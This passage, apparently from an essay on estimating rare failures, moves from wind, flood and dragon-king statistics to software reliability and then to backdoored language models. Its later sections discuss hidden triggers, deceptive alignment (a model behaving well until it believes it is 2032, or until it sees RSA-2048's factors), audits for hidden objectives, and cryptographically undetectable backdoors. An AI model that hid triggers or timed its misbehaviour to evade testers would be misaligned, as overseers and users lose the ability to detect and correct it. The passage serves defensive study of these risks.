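| Townsville | 25 | 65 m/s | 78 m/s |
| Brisbane | 11 | 66 m/s | 74 m/s |
| Sydney | 20 | 45 m/s | 53 m/s |
| Onslow | 30 | 98 m/s | 88 m/s |

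By chance, none of Darwin's 12 annual maxima came from a cyclone, so the single curve gave almost the same answer as Vickery's estimate of 44.5 m/s for thunderstorms alone. Wind load grows with the square of speed, so a structure designed for 46 m/s would face about two and a half times its design load at 72 m/s. The single curve gave a lower speed than the separated estimate in nine of the ten cities, all except Onslow.

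Nobody has 1,000 years of Australian wind records, so these differences show only how far two estimates disagree. Vickery also tested the single-curve method on artificial 30-year records generated from his own fitted distributions, so he knew the correct values. For Brisbane, the correct value was 74 m/s, and the middle 80% of the single-curve estimates ran from 48 to 77 m/s. Switching to a heavier-tailed Fréchet curve moved that range to 52 to 93 m/s, which introduced serious overestimates without eliminating the underestimates. This agrees with Schwarzer and Niekum's finding that a more flexible tail does not make up for a missing component.

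How wind is measured also affects which causes matter. Thunderstorms produced about a quarter of Sydney's highest annual gusts, but none of the highest hourly averages in 18 years. In two severe thunderstorms, gusts passed 50 m/s while the hourly average stayed near 10 m/s, well below what ordinary gales reach every year. An engineer with only hourly averages could have missed the most dangerous kind of gust.

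The method covers only the causes on the engineer's list. Vickery left out tornadoes because Australian data were scarce and tornadoes mostly struck thinly populated areas, but he cites a study of a site in the American Midwest where tornadoes dominated beyond a return period of 1,000 years. The engineer must also extrapolate the curve for each cause. In the same proceedings, Emil Simiu considers Moline, Illinois, which he treats as free of hurricanes. The wind that would bring a typical structure there to its yield stress has a return period of 1,600 years under a Gumbel distribution and 70,400 years under a Rayleigh distribution, which has a lighter tail. He found that the Rayleigh distribution fitted better at most American stations.

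### Floods

Rain, melting snow, hurricanes and the release of ice jams can all flood the same river. The US Geological Survey's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, known as Bulletin 17C, suggests a separate frequency curve for each type of flood when the causes are distinct and largely independent. In California's Sierra Nevada, for example, hydrologists separate the rain floods of November to March from the snowmelt floods of April to July.

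Separate curves need enough floods of each kind, and Bulletin 17C notes that sparse records can rule out the method or make its results less reliable. But *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis* (2001) found that single curves underestimated the hurricane component at Massachusetts gauges with little data. According to *A multivariate statistical framework for mixed storm types in compound flood analysis* (Maduwantha, Wahl and colleagues, 2024), most coastal studies that combine storm surge, rainfall and river flow still assume a single population.

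Hydrologists can also fit two components without labelling each flood. In *A New Proposal for Optimizing Maximum Hydrological Events Fitting with Flexible TCEV*, Ta, Valdes-Abellan and colleagues (2026) use a product of two Gumbel distributions. On a suitable scale, this looks like two straight lines joined at a bend, which hydrologists call the "dog-leg effect". They look for the best place to divide the data, with at least three points on each side, and use the two-part curve only if one line is more than 1.5 times as steep as the other. They also give the highest values extra weight, because frequent small events otherwise dominate the fit and hide errors in the tail.

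This approach needs the rare cause to appear in the record. The slopes in the invented wind example differ by a factor of about 2.7, so a long enough record would show the bend. But only about 2% of 30-year records would contain three hurricanes.

Bulletin 17C does not evaluate methods for mixed populations. It tells hydrologists to treat the record as one population when they cannot separate floods by an objective and physically meaningful criterion. This rule avoids arbitrary sorting, but it means they fit a single curve in the cases they understand least.

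Hydrologists can also use evidence from before the gauge record. In June 1965 Plum Creek, in Colorado, peaked at 154,000 cubic feet per second, more than 34 times the second-largest peak in its gauge record, which was 4,430 in 1969. A hydrologist fitting a curve in 1964 would have had only these far smaller readings to work from. Historical and geological evidence suggests that the 1965 flood may have been the largest in more than 900 years. Bulletin 17C recommends keeping such a flood in the analysis and using this evidence to account for the longer period. River terraces can also provide an upper limit on past floods. Those along part of the North Platte River, in Wyoming, indicate that no flood there has exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second in 7,000 years.

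### Dragon kings

Hydrologists sort floods by causes they already understand, whereas the physicist Didier Sornette has tried to infer a special cause from an event's extreme size. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, notes that the sizes of many things, including earthquakes, cities and forest fires, roughly follow a power law, but argues that some of the largest events do not belong to the same distribution as the rest. The usual view is that a huge earthquake is a small one that happened not to stop. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, call an event a "dragon king" if it is exceptionally large (a king) and arises from a mechanism that affects other events less or not at all (a dragon).

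The first evidence came from stock markets. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in one day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet many crashes of that size have occurred in recent decades. Sornette and Anders Johansen therefore measured drawdowns, the total losses from a peak to the next low. One curve described about 99% of them, but the largest were 10 to 100 times more frequent than it predicted. Daily returns had shown no such excess. Sornette attributes the excess in drawdowns to investors imitating one another and to some trading strategies that require selling into a falling market, so that losses lead to further losses.

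An experiment on epileptic seizures in rats gives better evidence of a mechanism, because the researchers could control it. They used a convulsant drug, which strengthens the coupling between neurons. In nine rats given a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats given the highest dose they could tolerate, most seizures still followed a power law, but there were more very large ones than it predicts. This matches a general model in which strongly coupled units sometimes all discharge together. It also shows that ordinary and exceptional events can occur in the same system, although data from the low-dose rats alone would not have revealed the exceptional ones.

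### How strong is the evidence?

An extreme value can be far larger than the others by chance. For a power law in which the fraction of values above x is proportional to x^(−μ), the probability that the largest value is at least r times the second largest is r^(−μ). City sizes have μ close to 1, so in about one country in five, the largest city should be at least five times the size of the second largest without any special mechanism. Sornette observed that Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would predict, but this is weak evidence of a special mechanism by itself.

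*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) presents two tests intended to identify even one anomalous event, or dragon king, among a few tens of observations. The tests flagged London, Moscow and St Petersburg among cities, and Paris among French urban areas, but found no dragon king in Germany. The German result is reassuring because it shows that the tests do not flag every capital or largest city.

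Results can still depend on the test. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 analysis of nuclear accidents, found a statistically significant group of outliers by fitting a two-part distribution. However, only 15 accidents were above its threshold, and four of those looked like outliers. A separate test of the three largest events gave p-values between 0.086 and 0.11, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Sornette himself writes that no single method can diagnose dragon kings and that researchers need "a battery of tools". Using several tests is reasonable given how much the systems differ, but it makes false positives more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

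Whether large earthquakes seem unusually common can also depend on how researchers divide the data. Along some individual faults, they are more common than expected from the number of smaller ones. Critics reply that this excess disappears when the data cover the whole region, so it may result from analysing each fault separately. The dispute remains open. Li and colleagues cite evidence that earthquakes above a magnitude of about 8.1 follow a different distribution in 14 subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides under another, but they acknowledge that seismology lacks a usable framework for deciding whether large earthquakes are special. Their second criterion, that dragon kings arise within a system, is also loose, because they include outside shocks such as the meteorite associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs.

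*Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) used another test on natural disasters, financial crashes and electricity prices, and concluded that some outliers to power laws are real. Sornette had also claimed that dragon kings may be predictable, which the paper called controversial and unproven. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, are more confident that dragon kings exist in many systems, but they too call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

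Dragon-king tests check whether a large value already in the data belongs with the others, so even a perfect test would not warn a developer who is forecasting from a sample without failures. If someone deleted Paris from a list of French cities, the remaining sizes would follow a power law and the test would find no outlier.

### Knowing the cause beforehand

Before they fit the curve, meteorologists already know that hurricanes exist. They can recognize one when it arrives, count those that miss the town, and use measurements from a long stretch of coast to estimate how strong the next one might be. For Onslow, Vickery had data on 64 cyclones, far more than a single gauge would have recorded as annual maxima.

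Developers have similar knowledge about some causes of failure. They can sort queries by length or language, and if they have recovered a trigger phrase, they can search past traffic for it. But if a model has learned a trigger that nobody suspects, developers can't sort queries by it, count independently how often it occurs, or fit a separate curve to multiply by the first. There was no sign of cyclones in Darwin's 12 annual maxima either, but Vickery included them because meteorologists had already observed them elsewhere.

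## Ways to detect or bound a mechanism the sample did not show

Meteorologists had records of cyclones from elsewhere, but a developer worried about an unknown trigger in a language model has no such record and needs other evidence. The available methods range from checking the tested scores to analysing the model's weights. Developers could learn more from some of these methods than from others, but only by making stronger assumptions.

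### Checks on the fitted tail

The standard check in extreme value statistics is a threshold-stability plot. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to all scores above a threshold, raises the threshold, and fits again. If the excesses over a threshold u follow this distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, the excesses over any higher threshold v follow it too, with the same ξ and a scale of

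σ + ξ(v − u)

The tail's estimated shape parameter should stay constant as the threshold rises. If it drifts, the tail's shape is still changing above the first threshold, so that threshold was too low.

The plot is hard to read with few data. When the true ξ is near 0, an estimate from k scores above the threshold has a standard error of about 1/√k. In the earlier worked example, the fitted line forecast a worst-query risk of 0.004 for ten million queries, and a trigger phrase raised the true value to 0.99. The 50 highest of 1,000 scores give a 95% interval for ξ of about −0.28 to 0.28. If we extend the tail with each of these two values and leave the scale unchanged, the forecasts are 0.000007 and almost 1. This range includes 0.99, but it would do so whether or not the trigger existed.

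A larger evaluation would usually make the developer more confident in a forecast that is too low by a factor of about 100 or more. If the line holds for the top 5% of scores, an evaluation of 100,000 queries has 5,000 scores to fit, and the forecast narrows to between about 0.001 and 0.01. The sample still has a 90% chance of not containing the phrase.

Held-out forecasts are a more direct check. The developer fits the line to 1,000 queries, forecasts the highest score among the other 99,000, and compares the forecast with the actual score. An accurate forecast is evidence that the tail stays regular up to about one query in 100,000. If the phrase is among the held-out queries, the forecast will fail badly and the developer will have a warning. But the chance of this is about 10%, the same as the chance of finding the phrase by looking at the highest score among all 100,000 queries. Repeating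 the check with hundreds of random splits reduces noise but adds no queries.

Monitoring after release provides more queries. If a model receives a billion a day, the phrase would appear in about 1,000 of them. A grader that reads one answer in 1,000 and recognizes half of the harmful ones would flag its first triggered answer after about two days, by which time the model would have given about 2,000 harmful answers. That delay is acceptable if the failure is garbled text, but not if one failure could do irreversible damage. Releasing the model to a few users first limits the early harm, but the developer then has to decide how far a clean record justifies a wider release.

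### How far a clean record goes

Designers of aircraft software faced the same decision. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

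Butler and Finelli then asked whether extrapolation could shorten the test. Reliability growth models use the record of earlier bug fixes to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a log scale. A system that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability below about 3 × 10^(−15), which the line reaches after 23 bugs are removed. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 10^14 test inputs, or 340,000 years. Even when they assumed that the line held exactly over 11 further orders of magnitude, the method failed because programmers have to find the bugs before they can remove them.

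Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real users would type. The limits are then the supply of realistic queries and the reliability of the judge. Systems that act rarely also take less time to test. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard, if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. They add that real-time systems are seldom like this, but an AI system that makes one important decision a month might be, if the test cases resembled the real ones closely enough.

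Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is relatively modest. The reason is clearest in Bayesian terms, where the evaluator starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible trigger rates ε, and updates it after the tests. Suppose every triggered query fails visibly and no other query fails. After m clean queries, the chance that the next n are also clean is

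E[(1 − ε)^(m+n)] / E[(1 − ε)^m]

where E is the average over the prior. The table gives this chance for a million more queries after 1,000 clean tests.

| Belief about ε before testing | Chance that the next million queries are clean |
|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.1% |
| Every order of magnitude from one in a billion up to 1 is equally likely | 48% |
| 50% that ε is zero, 50% that it is one in a million | 68% |
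| 50% that ε is zero, otherwise every value is equally likely | 99.9% |

The test results are identical in all four rows, so the differences come only from the prior. In the first row, the formula reduces to (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). When n equals m, this is about one half, which is close to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 rule that a clean record of any length supports only an even chance of another clean period of the same length.

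The last row looks reassuring because of the assumption that every non-zero value of ε is equally likely. Under that assumption, a trigger that exists is almost certainly common, and 1,000 tests are enough to rule out common triggers. The third row has the same 50% chance of no trigger, but any trigger is rare, so the tests lower the probability of a trigger by less than 0.03 percentage points. Safety researchers worry about failures like those in the third row, since developers find and fix the common ones.

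### Priors chosen to be pessimistic

Few evaluators could defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two probabilities, then uses the prior that matches them and gives the least confidence. Suppose an evaluator will commit only to a 50% chance that the trigger rate ε is zero. After 1,000 clean tests, the least favourable prior puts the other 50% on a rate of about eight in a million. At that rate, a failure is unlikely in 1,000 tests but very likely in a million queries. Under this prior, the chance of a million further queries without a failure is 50.2%, barely above the evaluator's initial 50%. A million clean tests would raise this lower bound to 83%.

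*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the same limit under more detailed constraints. As the required number of future successes grows, the guaranteed confidence falls to the smallest posterior probability that the software has no faults. If a deployment is much larger than the evaluation, an argument from clean tests therefore depends on a reason to believe the mechanism does not exist.

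These calculations also treat the tests as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption and finds that, when the other evidence is weak, further clean runs can lower an assessor's confidence. This can happen because a very long clean run could come from a reliable system or from an unreliable one whose tests all resemble one another. A related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), describes prior beliefs under which allowing for dependence barely lowers confidence. A developer whose test queries all came from one prompt template would struggle to justify such beliefs.

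### Testing for particular mechanisms

A developer who can name a possible mechanism can test it directly, with far fewer test cases than random sampling would need. Suppose one conversation in a million is long enough that a chatbot may stop following its safety instructions. The developer writes 300 conversations of that length and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in such conversations is below about 1%, so they add at most about one failure per 100 million conversations overall. A random sample would need about 300 million conversations to include 300 that long.

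The same method works for any list of conditions, such as languages, dates, topics and kinds of tool. If condition i accounts for a fraction wᵢ of queries and the tests bound its failure rate at bᵢ, then

overall failure rate ≤ w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₀b₀

where the last term covers all queries that meet none of the conditions. (A strict 95% bound on the total needs slightly larger values of b, because several bounds must hold at once.) A trigger that nobody listed stays in the last term, where only random sampling covers it.

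Audits try to find mechanisms nobody listed. Researchers measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or programs to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what it was. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model without its weights or training data, did not. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source copy of this model and a separate comparison of lie-detection techniques on a varied set of dishonest models, so outside researchers can test their own methods.

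Testing an audit on planted behaviours gives its detection rate, which determines how much a clean result should reduce suspicion. If an audit never raises a false alarm and finds a fraction d of real triggers, a clean result multiplies the odds of a trigger by 1 − d. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models, so d is about 0.88. A clean scan would therefore lower a developer's estimated probability of a trigger from 10% to about 1.3%. If the trigger had a rate of one in a million, 1,000 clean queries would barely lower that estimate.

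The result of the same calculation depends heavily on whether the planted triggers resemble the real one. Most of those 41 models had seen their trigger unusually often in training. If the scanner found only 20% of triggers learned from a few hundred pretraining documents, a clean scan would lower the suspicion only from 10% to 8%. Researchers can't measure d for mechanisms they haven't thought to plant.

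Running several audits helps to the extent that they miss different triggers. Suppose five scanners each detect half of all triggers, and none of them finds one in a model. If their misses are independent, a 10% suspicion that the model has a trigger falls to 0.3%. If all five look for recurring phrases and miss the same triggers, it falls only to about 5%. It therefore makes sense to combine methods that use different evidence, such as the training data, the weights, and the model's answers.

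Positive results are easier to interpret. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, but when a scanner returns a phrase, the developer can enter it into the model and see what happens. A suspicion score alone can't be checked this way. If a method that returned only a score flagged 88% of models with a trigger and 5% of clean ones, and one model in 100 had a trigger, only about 15% of flagged models would have one.

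### Estimating risk from the model's structure

The Alignment Research Center hopes to do without any examples of the failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates its approach with an AI system that checks every input for signs of the current year. The system behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well during training and testing.

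A red team would have to write an input that convinces the model that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice that other details don't fit. The red team doesn't know who will be president in 2032 or what else will have changed. Hilton suggests randomizing these details. This produces a distribution of inputs, most of them unconvincing, but a few may happen to get everything right.

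Suppose the model checks for three such details, and each is right in one random document in 1,000. A convincing document then appears once in a billion, too rarely for sampling to find. An estimator that examined the weights might identify three internal units, one for each detail, that trigger the harmful behaviour when all three are active. A few thousand documents would be enough to estimate how often each unit is active, and multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion. The developer would not need to know what any of the units responds to.

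Multiplication is valid only if the three details vary independently. They might not in ordinary traffic, but here the red team draws them at random, which makes independence much easier to defend. But the random documents don't resemble real traffic, so the estimate doesn't measure the failure rate in use. The developer can still use it to compare models, or train a model to lower it.

The argument rests on four premises:

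1. A catastrophe detector, a program or weaker AI system that judges outputs, has a reasonable chance of recognizing any catastrophic one, and a useful model can almost always avoid setting it off.
2. A deceptive model sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity.
3. The developer can describe a range of inputs wide enough to include some of these mistakes.
4. An estimator can detect the resulting probability from the model's structure even if no sampled input shows the behaviour.

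The second premise makes the estimator's task easier. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless model to take by chance, so a model that sometimes chooses them will produce them far more often than a harmless one. An estimate could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two models. The earlier bound on detection does not apply because this estimator also uses the model's weights.

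### Inputs, detectors and hard problems

One of the Center's objections to its own plan is that a deceptive model might wait for an input that no red team can produce. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critical post by a former researcher at the Center, repeats Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. The model can check proposed factors without error by multiplying them. If both factors have 1,024 binary digits, a random number of that length has less than a one in 10^307 chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimator would return a probability too small to affect training. The former researcher knows of no proposed solution, though the Center expects this case to require more sophisticated versions of the method.

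A catastrophe detector that is weaker than the model it judges may be unable to recognize some catastrophic actions, and a model that knew which ones could choose among them without raising the estimate. A detector with even a small chance of recognizing each catastrophe would still be useful. Detectors can also raise false alarms, as image classifiers do on specially altered pictures. If harmless models set the detector off once in a billion inputs and deceptive models misbehave once in a trillion, the estimate cannot be used to tell them apart.

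Computational complexity is a more general obstacle. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which allows three variables to take any combination of true and false values except one. A random input satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, and for 100 randomly chosen clauses the average probability of satisfying them all is

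(7/8)^100 ≈ 0.0000016

A particular formula might have many solutions or none, and for large formulas finding out can be infeasible.

The Center replies that the estimate needs to be only as good as the information that went into the model. If the formula was random, 0.0000016 is a reasonable estimate, and no information used in training would improve it. If training selected the formula because it had many solutions, the estimate is badly wrong. But in that case the training run was an efficient process that used information about those solutions, so a second process using a similar amount of compute might be able to use it too. The Center wants to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and update it at every training step.

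The whole programme depends on this reply, which is also its least precise part. *Low Probability Estimation* could not explain what it means for a training process to "know" how likely a behaviour is, even though its author had spent a year at the Center. If the phrase refers to the model's own expectation of when its opportunity will come, the developer has to extract a belief that the model may be hiding, which is an older problem that the Center has not solved.

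The post also gives a reason to doubt that structural estimates could predict ordinary failure rates. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would appear together in eight prompts in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and the model's weights need not reflect this correlation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that developers have to learn about users from samples. It argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data the way gradient descent has shaped the model, to look good to its developers and possibly to fool them.

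### Results for untrained networks

The Alignment Research Center now measures its progress against plain sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has a short formal explanation that an algorithm could use to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which loosely means that it cannot rely on unseen inputs behaving like seen ones. Suppose the algorithm starts with an estimated average of 0 for a circuit, then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. It may count those 100 inputs but must leave its estimate for the rest at 0. This rule forbids the inference that a tail forecast depends on. In the version of the conjecture most relevant to safety, a second program builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training does.

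*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to approximate the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, without sampling inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes its cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. These departures are small in wide random networks, so a few orders are enough. For a given accuracy and number of layers, the theoretical running time is shorter than that of sampling by a factor equal to the width of the network.

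The advantage is largest for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The typical error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would produce such an event in about one run in 100. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method estimated average outputs less accurately than sampling did. It also often takes longer to run, because the researchers have not optimized the code. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random versions of several mathematical problems, including the logical formulas above.

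Quadratic Logit Decomposition had already beaten plain sampling on rare outputs of small language models, although it lost to the search methods. Those models were trained, whereas a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no triggers. The cumulant method relies on departures from a normal distribution being small, but a trigger is a very large departure. If a unit outputs 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise, its third cumulant relative to its standard deviation is about 1,000, its fourth a million and its fifth a billion, so a method that keeps only the first few cumulants leaves out the largest terms.

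In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. The estimator would need extra "advice" about which large departures to track. Hilton similarly says that an estimator can't necessarily find a backdoor efficiently and may need someone to point it out. For an unknown trigger, the difficulty is therefore in finding the advice rather than in estimating the probability.

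In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director divides the programme into two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely, is that every regular behaviour of a computation has an explanation. The second, which the director considers less than 50% likely, is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. That chance could still justify the research, since success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but developers cannot base release decisions on the research now.

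### When inspection cannot work

Cryptography limits what testing can reveal about a finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier before delivering it to a customer. No efficient tester who can only query the modified classifier will find an input on which it differs from the original. The modified classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if so. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input in a practical amount of time.

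The second theorem covers customers who can read the weights. For certain simple training methods that use random numbers, the trainer can plant a backdoor by choosing those numbers dishonestly. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from honestly trained ones, even with access to the training data.

A forecast of failures among ordinary queries can remain accurate despite such a backdoor, because ordinary users will practically never type a valid signature by chance. The forecast becomes wrong once someone with the key starts using the backdoor. The probability of failure then depends on the attacker's plans, so no analysis of the model could determine it.

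The Alignment Research Center draws a similar conclusion from indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. Most cryptographers believe it is possible. If someone obfuscated a model's weights this way, analysing the model would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms, which a company that downloads finished weights from a stranger can't do.

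Defence is possible against a weaker attacker. In the Alignment Research Center paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on the trigger while keeping it the same on nearly all other inputs. The defender then sees the altered function and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have little hope of detecting it.

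One defence against a backdoor is to relearn the function. The defender runs the altered function on many random inputs, fits a new function from the same class to the results, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The trigger is rare enough to hide from an evaluator, so the random inputs almost certainly miss it too. The new function should therefore give the original answer on the suspicious input, and a disagreement exposes the backdoor.

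The method works if the class of functions is simple enough for a sample of this kind to determine the rest of the function. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, a class is defendable essentially when its VC dimension is small compared with 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of yes-or-no answers. With limited computing power, any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples also has an efficient defence. The reverse does not hold, because small decision trees are easier to defend than to learn.

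The class of all programs of reasonable size has no efficient defence if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive theorems don't guarantee a defence for them. The negative theorems concern attackers who design the function to resist analysis, and they don't show that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden. A developer who trained the model honestly and kept the data, the random numbers and the checkpoints has evidence unavailable to the customer in these theorems.
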